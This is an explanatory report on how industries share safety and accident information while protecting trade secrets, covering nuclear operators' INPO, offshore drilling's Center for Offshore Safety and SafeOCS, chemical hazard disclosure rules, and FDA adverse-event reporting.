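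The consumer group produced no witnesses and relied on common-sense arguments. It pointed out that utilities already had to file public event reports with the NRC, which often revealed human error, and that nobody claimed those were untruthful. It argued that a worker who had made a mistake would worry more about his employer, who received INPO's reports, than about a newspaper. It also argued that the NRC did not need anyone's goodwill because it could issue subpoenas and controlled the utilities' licences.

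The judge admitted that testimony could not settle whether people would become less candid. He ruled for the NRC again because both organisations believed people would, and he expected that belief alone to make the two collaborators wary of each other and lead them to fight over every document. He also found it ironic that a different exemption would probably have protected the same reports if the NRC's own investigators had written them.

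The judge gave great weight to INPO's threat to provide no more information if what it had shared was published. A body that can make such a threat has a strong case for secrecy whether or not secrecy does any good. The group's point about candour was also fair, but its comparison with the public event reports was weaker, because operators can list events honestly without discussing honestly who was careless and why.

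In 1991 another appeal panel found the evidence insufficient, but the full D.C. Circuit then took up the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains that the court kept the 1974 test for information that companies must supply. Information they supply voluntarily, the court ruled, is confidential if it is of a kind that its owner "would not customarily release to the public". The judges reasoned that the government's main interest in such information is in continuing to receive it. INPO won by seven votes to four because it never published its reports. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarises Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent, which objected that the rule departed from precedent, conflicted with a law meant to promote disclosure, and took no account of what the information was about.

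The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 22, 1993. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993) describes guidance that treated information as voluntarily submitted unless the agency had actually used its power to require it. The NRC therefore had a reason to keep requesting INPO's reports rather than ordering INPO to supply them, because an order would have subjected the reports to the stricter test.

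*Argus Leader* removed most of that distinction in 2019 by applying to all commercial information roughly the same test that *Critical Mass* had applied to voluntary information. INPO's reports should still qualify for protection, since INPO keeps them private and supplies them to the NRC under a promise of confidentiality. To withhold the reports, the NRC would now also have to foresee some harm from releasing them, but the arguments INPO made in 1990 would probably meet that requirement.

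### Has INPO made plants safer?

American plants run better than they used to. In the early 1980s, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made at constant full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns in a year. The median output was above 93% at the end of 2024.

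These figures measure reliability more than safety. Fewer emergency shutdowns mean less strain on equipment and fewer chances for a crew to make a mistake, but a plant can run all year with a fault in equipment it needs only in an accident. The NRC's count of significant events, such as the loss of part of a safety system, comes closer to measuring safety. INPO's chairman told senators at a 1998 hearing that this count had fallen by a factor of 20 since 1985 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight*, 1999).

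It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined in 1979, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO's supporters can cite a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer model of how information moves through the industry, linked it to an existing model of a utility, and credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A simulation like this can show how shared lessons might improve a plant's performance, and by how much if its assumptions are right, but it cannot confirm those assumptions.

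There are other good explanations for the improvement. David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the 1998 hearing that the NRC deserved part of the credit, for instance because it had introduced a maintenance rule and required each plant to assess its own risks. Operators also had a financial reason to improve, because the electricity business was opening up to competition by the late 1990s and an idle reactor became harder to afford.

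Lochbaum also cautioned against taking the good figures at face value. Nine plants were shut at the time, most or all of them because their owners had lost track of how their emergency equipment was supposed to work. At one plant in Connecticut, the pipes of a safety system had been too small throughout the plant's 28 years of operation. An NRC team discovered this in 1996, during a period when INPO was evaluating every plant in the country every one to two years.

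However, GAO told the same hearing that competent management was perhaps the most important factor in running a plant safely, and that NRC inspectors avoided commenting on it in their reports. INPO's evaluators do judge managers directly, so INPO probably improved safety, but nobody has been able to say by how much.

The worst failure of the system came at Davis-Besse, the plant whose near miss had gone unheeded in 1977. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC regularly reviewed the plant.

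INPO responded thoroughly, but only after the damage had occurred. It blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, which peer evaluators should be good at noticing. It told every plant in the country to study the case with its managers, and in 2003 it began special visits to look for similar leaks.

INPO does not publish its evaluations, so outsiders can't readily check what its teams had written about Davis-Besse before 2002. If the teams overlooked the danger, INPO would need better evaluators, but if they noticed something and failed to get anyone to act, as happened at Peach Bottom, it would need more power over its members. People who live near a nuclear plant today can read the NRC's inspection reports and the utility's event reports, but not the findings of the INPO teams, who examine the plant most closely.

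### The reluctance of the reactor startups

INPO has recently had to persuade companies that did not live through Three Mile Island to join. Nine companies are taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new types of reactor. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April 2026 that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year, three others said they might take part at some point, and the rest gave no clear answer.

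INPO's wider supplier programme fared better. It had 11 reactor vendors, including several newcomers that were not in the pilot, and INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies.

The hesitant companies had several reasons. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought newcomers saw INPO as more red tape because they had not yet benefited from fewer shutdowns. INPO had also developed around large conventional reactors. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said the company wanted to know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors before committing to INPO's framework.

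Trade secrets were another obstacle. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that a lot of intellectual property was involved and that developers understandably wanted to protect their designs. INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them so that INPO and the developers could talk at all.

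The utilities that founded INPO found sharing much easier because they bought their reactors from a few manufacturers and had no designs of their own to protect. Most also sold electricity as regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio would not lose customers by telling one in Pennsylvania how a valve had failed. When some utilities later had to compete, INPO's members kept sharing what they knew about running a plant, but they left out power-market data and agreed not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage.

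A startup's main asset is its design, and many of the new developers also want to own and run the reactors they design. If one of them reports why a new kind of cooling system leaked, a rival may learn how the system works, and investors may decide that the design is a failure. A company with no plant running also has less fear of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. A utility with six reactors could lose billions if an accident elsewhere led the government to close them, while a startup would lose future business.

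Much of INPO's knowledge has little to do with reactor design. Place pointed out that the steam and generating equipment in new plants is often similar to that in old ones, and that people make mistakes in any plant. Companies could share lessons about equipment and human error freely and keep nondisclosure agreements for the reactor itself. Insurers may eventually settle whether companies share, because they refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

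Until then, the new companies' reluctance matters more because the NRC plans to inspect power plants less. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the reduction by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable for plants that INPO has been evaluating for decades, but much weaker for companies that have not joined INPO.

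## What happened when offshore oil and gas tried to follow the nuclear example?

Offshore drillers are more like the new reactor companies than the old utilities, because they compete with one another and many have proprietary methods to protect. They tried to copy INPO after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which three companies had helped to cause.

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig above it. Eleven men died. BP was in charge, but Transocean operated the rig and employed nine of the dead, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. Eight months earlier, another well that Halliburton had cemented, off Australia, had blown out after its cement seal failed.

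In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling urged the industry to create its own version of INPO. The chapter opens by quoting Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, as saying "Safety is not proprietary". He had told the commissioners that his company shared its best practices for that reason.

### The case for a drillers' INPO

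The commission thought drillers had the same motive as nuclear operators, since one company's blowout could cause all of them to lose access to the Gulf. After Macondo, the government did suspend deepwater drilling. The industry also had room to improve. From 2004 to 2009, offshore worker deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Companies had reported 79 losses of well control (uncontrolled flows of oil or gas) in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, so there were plenty of accidents to study.

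Government inspectors could not oversee offshore operations alone, because the industry paid experts far more than the government did. The commission wanted a safety institute whose staff would inspect those operations with engineers borrowed from member companies. The staff would share their findings while protecting proprietary information. The government could make membership a condition of drilling leases, since it controls the seabed.

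The commission also explained why the nuclear model would not fit exactly. The nuclear industry had 26 utilities running reactors of a few known designs at 66 fixed sites. Offshore rigs move from well to well, and the rock and equipment can change with each move. Offshore companies range from global giants to small independents, and all hire contractors for critical work. Executives would also want assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

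Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal offshore regulator, warned that inspections might reveal technical and confidential information that companies would not want to share with one another. This was a reasonable concern about new drilling methods, but much of what went wrong at Macondo involved no trade secrets. Halliburton's managers let the cement job continue, apparently without first getting good test results, and the rig's crew did not watch the well closely enough. Companies could share lessons like these without describing how they drill.

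The commission was firmest that the new institute should be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), because the API leads the writing of the industry's technical standards but is also its main lobbyist. The API had spent years resisting a rule that would make every operator adopt a safety management system, and it had opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped to identify risks.

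### The Center for Offshore Safety

The API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 as part of its own organisation. The industry funds it, and companies choose whether to join.

The former federal regulator who writes the blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety management systems, influencing the industry's safety culture and spreading good practice. He is much more critical of its data. The Center's members accounted for 78% of offshore hours worked in 2024, but the non-members included Cox, which had by far the most violations that year, and many small Gulf operators. The members included only two drilling contractors, neither of them Transocean, and none of the contractors that run production platforms.

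The Center's figures leave out accidents that non-member contractors have while working for non-member operators. This is a large gap because contractors worked 84% of all hours in 2024, according to the *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). BSEE was the offshore safety regulator until July 2026, when the government merged it into a new Marine Minerals Administration.

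According to the blog, the Center recorded only 3 of the 12 occupational deaths between 2020 and 2024. Official sources give different totals. BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* list eight, after subtracting two deaths in 2020 that BSEE classed as non-occupational. The blog adds four people who died in 2022 when a helicopter crashed on a platform's landing deck. BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) gives 13, including three deaths from COVID-19 but apparently not the helicopter crash.

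| Year | Center | Blog | Official incident table | Official slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 8 | 13 |

The totals differ partly because other agencies investigate deaths involving helicopters, diving or lifeboats. By any of these counts, the Center recorded fewer than half of the deaths.

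Membership in the Center explains most of the gap. Of the nine deaths that only the blog counts, at least six happened at non-members' operations: the four in the helicopter crash, another in 2022, and one in 2021 at a company called Fieldwood. The blog identifies only one, in 2024, that happened during work for a member. The members' 78% share of activity applies to 2024 alone, and one helicopter crash accounts for a third of the 12 deaths, so it would also be misleading to compare that share with the members' quarter of the deaths. But a safety manager who relied on the Center's figures would have seen no deaths in 2022, when at least five people died.

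### Reporting to a statistical agency

The government built a separate system called SafeOCS, named for the Outer Continental Shelf, the federal seabed beyond the states' coastal waters. BSEE sponsors the system and since 2013 has relied on the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to develop and run it. The bureau had already run confidential reporting systems for railways and city transit. Like MITRE in aviation, the bureau is a trusted third party with no power to fine a driller or shut down a rig.

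The bureau's promise of secrecy rests on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA), which protects information that people give to federal statistical agencies in confidence. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019) describes how the law applies to a driller's report. The bureau may use the report only for statistics unless the company agrees to another use. No one can get it through a court order or a Freedom of Information Act request, and courts cannot admit it as evidence. No government agency may demand a copy or use the report to punish anyone, and BSEE may not use the raw data to write new rules. Any official or contractor who deliberately leaks a report faces criminal and civil penalties.

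SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026) confirms that even BSEE cannot see data that identify a company. This protection is stronger than that of the airlines' statute, which does not keep reports out of court. But CIPSEA protects only the report of an event, so BSEE can still inspect a faulty valve, and a plaintiff can presumably still question the crew who worked with it.

The law requires operators to send some reports to SafeOCS, and others are voluntary. Operators must report failures of two kinds of equipment: the valves that stop leaks and pollution during production, and the equipment that controls a well during drilling and other work on it. The second kind includes the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well that can seal it in an emergency. When well-control equipment fails to meet its specification, the operator has 30 days to notify the bureau and the manufacturer.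 It must also start an investigation within 120 days and finish it within another 120. The manufacturer therefore learns of the fault directly and can change the design.

Reporting near misses is voluntary. BSEE originally wanted individual workers to report them as they happened, but companies asked to submit the reports themselves after checking the details. This arrangement makes the data more reliable but gives less help to workers who fear their employers. In a survey that Transocean commissioned weeks before the Macondo blowout, 46% of crew members thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

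In the near-miss pilot, which ended in 2019, each company uploaded records in its own format. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics converted them to a common one and merged duplicate accounts of the same event. Company experts then studied the combined data in secure rooms, where they could see their own firm's records but not a rival's. Before publication, reviewers checked that nobody could work out which company an event came from. These steps dealt with most of the obvious fears about exposure, yet only nine of the roughly 100 companies the bureau counted as eligible joined. The voluntary programme has continued since the pilot ended, and in 2026 the bureau applied to renew it.

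### What the equipment reports show

Mandatory reporting grew quickly at first. BSEE (2018) announced that participation had risen from 3% to 59%, but did not define participation. Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing* gives higher figures for 2017, when 18 of the 25 active operators (72%) and 45 of 59 rigs (76%) reported failures.

The pooled reports show which parts fail disproportionately often. Pressure regulators make up less than 3% of the components in a typical underwater system, but they accounted for 11.4% of the failures between 2017 and 2023. The 11.4% figure comes from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023), the latest annual report on this equipment as of August 2026. The bureau has also worked with manufacturers on a study of underground safety valves. It grouped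 the valves by design features so that engineers could compare similar valves from different makers.

Operators reported 1,431 failures of well-control equipment in 2017, including those reported late, and 337 in 2023. The bureau took the decline as a sign that the equipment was performing better, because the amount of well work had fallen only slightly. But the number of operators that reported any failures also fell, from 18 of 28 in 2017 to 9 of 22 in 2023. Some of the 13 that reported nothing in 2023 may have had no failures, especially if they did little work that year.

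Another set of records provides strong evidence of underreporting. Operators must send BSEE weekly reports of their work on each well, and the bureau searches these for failures that nobody reported to SafeOCS. For 2019 to 2023, it found 51 unreported cases in which a crew unexpectedly had to remove a blowout preventer from a well. The bureau's tables list 115 such removals in those years, so operators failed to report 44% of them, although the law required them to. Most of the unreported cases involved blowout preventers above the water, which are simpler than those on the seabed.

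Part of the apparent improvement probably comes from operators reporting less. Between 2019 and 2023, reported failures of underwater systems fell from 908 to 281, but removals of underwater blowout preventers only fell from eight to seven. Other explanations could also account for some of this difference, since removals are rare enough for chance to matter, and better maintenance could have prevented many small faults without preventing the worst ones.

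There is no clear sign that the Center or SafeOCS has made blowouts rarer. According to BSEE's figures, companies lost control of wells four times in 2021 and five times in each of the next two years. Relative to hours of drilling work, these were the three worst years since at least 2010. No company lost control of a well in 2024. The Center and SafeOCS may have prevented other accidents, but so may the safety management rule that the API had resisted and the government finally adopted in 2010.

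The Center gave willing companies a place to improve their safety systems and exchange lessons, but membership was voluntary, and many of the companies that other drillers had most reason to worry about did not join. A nuclear utility that left INPO would struggle to find insurance, whereas Cox could stay outside the Center and keep working in the Gulf. The commission had suggested that the government could use its power over leases to make drillers join, but the government never did so.

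The legal duty to report produced a much fuller record, with 5,562 equipment failures over seven years, but BSEE has trouble enforcing that duty. BSEE cannot legally see the reports, so when it finds a failure in an operator's weekly account, it may not know whether the operator told SafeOCS. BSEE could probably solve this without reading any report by requiring operators to show it a dated SafeOCS receipt for each failure.

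## How do chemical makers disclose hazards and accidents without giving away formulas?

A driller can report a failed valve without revealing much about how it drills. Chemical makers have a harder problem, because the name of an ingredient may be both what a poisoned worker's doctor needs and what a rival would most like to know. American law requires the maker to tell people who handle a product how it can harm them, but often lets the maker keep the identity of the hazardous substance secret.

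### One safety data sheet

The separation between hazard information and formulas is clearest in the Hazard Communication Standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. A maker that sells a hazardous chemical to an employer must supply a safety data sheet with 16 fixed sections, and the employer must keep the sheet where workers can read it.

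Suppose a company sells a metal cleaner that outperforms its rivals because it contains an unusual solvent, which makes up 12% of the mixture. The company wants to keep both facts secret. Parts of its data sheet might look like this:

- Section 2, hazards: Catches fire easily. Harmful if inhaled. Repeated exposure may damage the liver.
- Section 3, ingredients: Solvent, 7% to 13%. Name and exact percentage withheld as a trade secret.
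- Section 4, first aid: Move the person to fresh air and call a doctor.
- Section 8, protection: Butyl rubber gloves and forced ventilation.
- Section 11, toxicology: The doses at which rats developed liver damage.

The company may withhold the name and percentage only from section 3, and only if it can support its claim that they are trade secrets. OSHA (2017) told one inquirer that the company must state in that section that it has withheld information.

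A company that keeps an ingredient's exact percentage confidential must choose the narrowest range that fits from a list of 13. For an ingredient at 12%, it can't use the 10% to 30% range, because a narrower one also fits. Chemical Processing's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard* explains that OSHA took the ranges from Health Canada in 2024, and that companies could previously withhold the exact percentage without choosing a range from the list. Makers of mixtures have until November 2027 to comply, so some current safety data sheets may still follow the older rule.

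Suppose a worker breathes in a lot of the cleaner and collapses. If the doctor or nurse treating him decides that there is a medical emergency and that they need the solvent's name to treat him, the company must disclose it immediately. The company can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement once circumstances permit.

Getting the solvent's name takes longer when there is no emergency. A worker, a worker's representative or a health professional who looks after exposed workers must ask in writing and give a health reason, such as choosing protective equipment or testing the air. The request must also explain why information about the solvent's effects and how to control exposure would not be enough. The person asking must sign a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses, it must give its reasons and evidence in writing within 30 days, and the person can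 take the dispute to OSHA. Workers gained part of this right through a lawsuit by the steelworkers' union. OSHA (1985) changed its original rule after a federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider employees' access and its definition of a trade secret.

The standard never requires a company to reveal a secret manufacturing process, even to a doctor. This is sensible because a doctor treating liver damage needs to know what the patient inhaled but rarely how the factory made it.

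The arrangement works well when the maker knows the hazards and describes them honestly. But the standard does not require anyone to test a chemical, so if nobody has studied whether the solvent harms a developing foetus, the data sheet will contain little about that risk. An outside toxicologist who doesn't know the solvent's name can't search for research on similar substances and has to rely on the maker's interpretation of the evidence. After the 2014 Elk River spill in West Virginia, the data sheet was of little help because the chemical had barely been studied. Research into health effects is an accepted reason for requesting a name, but an academic with no connection to the exposed workers has no right to make the request.

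### What people inside the plant must know

A chemical that is fairly safe in a drum may be dangerous to make. OSHA's process safety standard, which took effect in 1992, covers plants that hold at least a set amount of a particularly hazardous chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate. Methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people.

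The standard requires a process hazard analysis, in which a team works out what could go wrong at each stage of production. Our company might make its solvent by slowly adding one liquid to another in a cooled tank, where the mixture heats up uncontrollably if the cooling fails. The team would then need the recipe, including which liquids these are, how fast they go in and at what temperature the reaction runs away. Guidance attached to the standard says that a data sheet is not enough for this work, and that companies must add information about the chemistry of the process.

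Paragraph (p) of the standard (eCFR) therefore requires employers to give necessary information, "without regard to possible trade secret status", to the people who compile safety information, help with the hazard analysis, write operating procedures, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies or audit compliance. Employers may require these people to sign confidentiality agreements. Other employees and their representatives can get access to trade secrets in the hazard analysis through the request procedure that applies to data sheets.

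Companies give up little under this rule. Only their employees and others working for them see the information, and the companies can sue anyone who reveals the secret. The companies also have their own reasons to prevent an explosion.

The standard also requires employers to investigate near misses that could have caused a catastrophic release. They must start within 48 hours, write a report, review it with the workers whose jobs it affects and keep it for five years. But the paragraph of the standard that sets these rules doesn't require them to send the report to other companies, or even to OSHA, so a competitor with the same kind of tank may never learn about a cooling failure.

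### Health studies in the regulator's files

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Section 14 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 2613) generally forbids EPA to disclose information that falls under Exemption 4 if the company has properly claimed confidentiality. But the ban does not cover health and safety studies of chemicals that are on sale, or of chemicals for which the Act requires testing or advance notice. If someone requests such a study under the Freedom of Information Act, EPA may not use Exemption 4 to refuse.

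Even under this exception, the Act does not authorise EPA to release anything in a study that would reveal how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the share of each ingredient in a mixture. EPA could therefore publish the finding that our solvent damaged rats' livers, but would have to black out a line saying that the solvent makes up 12% of the cleaner.

Companies and EPA have disagreed about whether EPA should release the solvent's name with the study. Duvall and Franz (2018) argued that EPA misread the Act when it decided to reveal secret chemical identities in most studies. They warned that a product's composition can be especially valuable to small businesses, and that disclosure could discourage innovation and drive jobs abroad. Some names reveal a process, for instance when a chemical is defined as the product of reacting two others. But Congress made an exception for processes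 and proportions, not for names in general. A study of an unnamed substance is also of limited use, because readers cannot compare it with other research or tell whether they have been exposed.

When a company keeps a chemical's name secret, the Act requires it to supply a generic name as a partial substitute. The generic name must describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable. EPA also assigns the chemical a unique code and puts that code on all public information about it, so readers can at least tell when two studies cover the same secret chemical.

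The table shows who can learn what about the cleaner.

| Information | Workers who use it | Clinician in an emergency | Hazard analysts at the maker's plant | Public, through EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from health and safety studies |
| Solvent's name | On request, for a health reason | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Exact percentage | On request, for a health reason | Yes | Yes | No |
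| Manufacturing process | No | No | Yes | No |

Public access also depends on working databases. *EPA Begins 30-Day Comment Period on 24 HHCB Studies* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that EPA relied on 24 industry studies in its draft assessment of a synthetic musk used in detergents and air fresheners. The public could not open those studies because of a fault in EPA's database. EPA fixed the fault in October 2026 and gave people another 30 days to comment on the studies.

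### Secrets that expire

Congress rewrote section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. A company that wants confidentiality must now state that it has protected the information, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not readily work it out from the product. A company official must certify that the statement is true. Chemical law still has a version of the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court dropped from Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act in 2019.

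For many claims, the company must also supply evidence. EPA must review nearly all claims to keep a chemical's name secret and at least a quarter of the other claims that need evidence, normally within 90 days. If it misses the deadline, the claim stands. Claims that need evidence expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension, and there is no limit on the number of extensions.

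Congress exempted several kinds of information from both the evidence requirement and the ten-year limit, including manufacturing processes, the full composition of mixtures, and the names of customers and suppliers. Companies can therefore keep most of what a rival would need to copy a product secret indefinitely, but if they want to hide the name of a chemical on the market, they must justify the secrecy again every ten years.

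The first confidentiality claims reached their time limit in June 2026. According to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the limit for a chemical's name runs from the first approved claim, and later filings cannot restart it. If a company does not request an extension in time, EPA may publish the information without further notice. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that the agency expected several thousand submissions to be affected by the end of 2027. Companies complained about the paperwork and worried that notices would go to people who had left. Those worries are understandable, but before 2016 a forgotten claim could keep information from the public for decades, whereas EPA can now publish the information once the claim expires.

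The law firm also describes a dispute over a much narrower disclosure. In a case brought by the Environmental Defense Fund, a judge ordered EPA to produce about 84 unredacted notices that companies had filed before making new chemicals. The order restricted how the documents could be used, but one of the companies, Arkema, argued that the restrictions were too weak and sued to stop EPA from producing its information. EPA missed the March 23, 2026 deadline and asked for a delay.

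Section 14 also requires EPA to reveal confidential information if it decides, without considering cost, that disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. In an emergency, EPA must give information to firefighters, police officers and poison control staff who need it, whereas OSHA's emergency rule requires disclosure only to the clinician treating the patient. But EPA may have no information to share about the exact mixture in a leaking tank.

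### Private lessons and public investigations

Chemical companies can tell one another about accidents and near misses through the Process Safety Incident Database. It is run by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a professional society, founded in 1985 in response to Bhopal. Participating companies submit accounts of incidents they think others could learn from, leaving out the company's name and anything else that would identify it. Only participants can read the accounts, and they have to contribute incidents of their own, which discourages free riding.

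An engineer planning a new cooling system can search the database for earlier failures and learn what went wrong without knowing where. But the engineer cannot learn how often such systems fail, because companies choose which incidents to submit. Airlines get closer to a true rate from ASIAS, which also collects data on routine flights. Regulators, residents and researchers cannot read the chemical database, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it prevents accidents. The Center shares some lessons more widely in the *Process Safety Beacon*, a free monthly bulletin for plant workers.

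The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents and publishes reports that name the company and explain the causes in detail. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, and it began work in 1998. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, and plaintiffs cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. A company can ask the Board to keep a record confidential by showing that publication would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but not if the record contains data on what the plant released.

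Every competitor can read the Board's reports, including small firms that would never join a database. But the Board can investigate only a fraction of accidents, usually after people have been hurt. It also depends on others to act on its recommendations. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reported in November that the Board had again urged plants to install equipment that lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance. The Board linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations to EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years.

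Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, reported that the Trump administration had asked Congress to abolish the Board, the only independent federal agency that investigates major chemical accidents. The Board was still operating in November 2026.

On May 26, 2026, a tank that could hold 900,000 gallons of chemicals burst at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, causing a deadly spill. Investigators later found that an inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026) shows that agencies were still investigating in late November. A rival would have learned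 nothing about how to make paper from the contractor's finding. Few of the facts that matter most after an accident like this are trade secrets, and a public investigator can usually report them without revealing a formula.

### Did Responsible Care make companies safer?

Bhopal also led the industry to regulate itself. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as process safety, pollution and telling neighbours about hazards. In the programme's first decade, members largely assessed themselves, and the association expelled no one for breaking the codes.

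*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the results using the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with EPA, for about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for a facility of its size in the same line of business. This let them compare a large chemical refinery with a small paint factory.

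The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a respectable label, and because there were no outside checks or penalties, it could get the label without changing much.

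A later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

But routine pollution doesn't reliably indicate the risk of explosions. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists studied nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Because companies choose whether to join, the economists relied on differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which made some companies more likely to join. This method works only if that pressure did not affect accidents in other ways, but companies under close watch by regulators might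 also have maintained their equipment more carefully.

If both results are right, members took accidents more seriously than emissions. That would make sense because one company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, as Bhopal did, while few people notice a slow decline in routine emissions.

The association tightened the programme in 2005 by requiring independent auditors to certify members' management systems. This dealt with part of King and Lenox's criticism, since companies could no longer rely entirely on their own word. However, these auditors check whether a company has procedures and follows them, not whether it has fewer accidents. The accident study covers only years before the change, so we can't tell from its 69% figure whether the auditors made any difference.

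## What must drug and device makers reveal about harm, and what may they redact?

Drug law protects formulas and factory methods much as chemical law does, but it makes far more information public about harm a product may have done to people. Anyone can look up individual reports of harm, which name the product and its maker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, said in March 2026 that it processes about six million reports a year, including those on food, cosmetics and animal drugs.

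### One reaction, from the patient to the database

Suppose a 58-year-old man starts taking a new arthritis drug and three weeks later is hospitalized with liver failure. The drug's label has no warning about the liver. His doctor suspects the drug and calls the manufacturer, though no federal law requires her to. She or the patient could also report directly to the FDA.

After that call the manufacturer has 15 calendar days to report the case to the FDA, because the reaction is serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include those that kill or disable people or put them in hospital. A reaction is unexpected if the current label doesn't list it. The company must also investigate, and it has another 15 days to pass on anything new it learns. If the label had already warned of liver failure, the case could have waited for the company's next periodic report, which is due every quarter for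 three years after approval and every year after that.

The company must report even if it doubts that the drug was to blame. To make this easier, the reporting rule lets the company deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused harm (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Offshore drillers have stronger protection, since courts cannot admit their SafeOCS reports as evidence.

Device makers have different deadlines. If a patient dies and a device may have contributed, the hospital must tell the FDA and the maker within 10 working days. For a serious injury, it normally tells only the maker. The maker then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. It must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again, so the system also captures some near misses. The deadline falls to five working days if the maker must act to prevent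 an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

The public entry for the man with liver failure would give the drug and its maker, his age and sex, a standard medical term for the reaction, and the outcome. It would not include the doctor's written account, which a member of the public would have to request. Public entries for devices do include a written account, and the FDA marks anything it has cut with a code, such as "(b)(4)" for confidential commercial information or "(b)(6)" for private details.

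The FDA removes the names of patients, clinicians and hospitals from drug reports, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Another FDA rule, section 20.63 (eCFR), prohibits the agency and manufacturers from identifying people who report voluntarily, even in response to most court orders. States may not pass laws requiring disclosure of their identities. The main exceptions are consent and a malpractice case between the patient and the person who reported.

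The same section bars a company from having its own name deleted on privacy grounds. In aviation, by contrast, MITRE withholds the airline's name from the other members. The FDA can name companies because the law requires them to report, but it relies on the goodwill of doctors and patients, so it hides their names.

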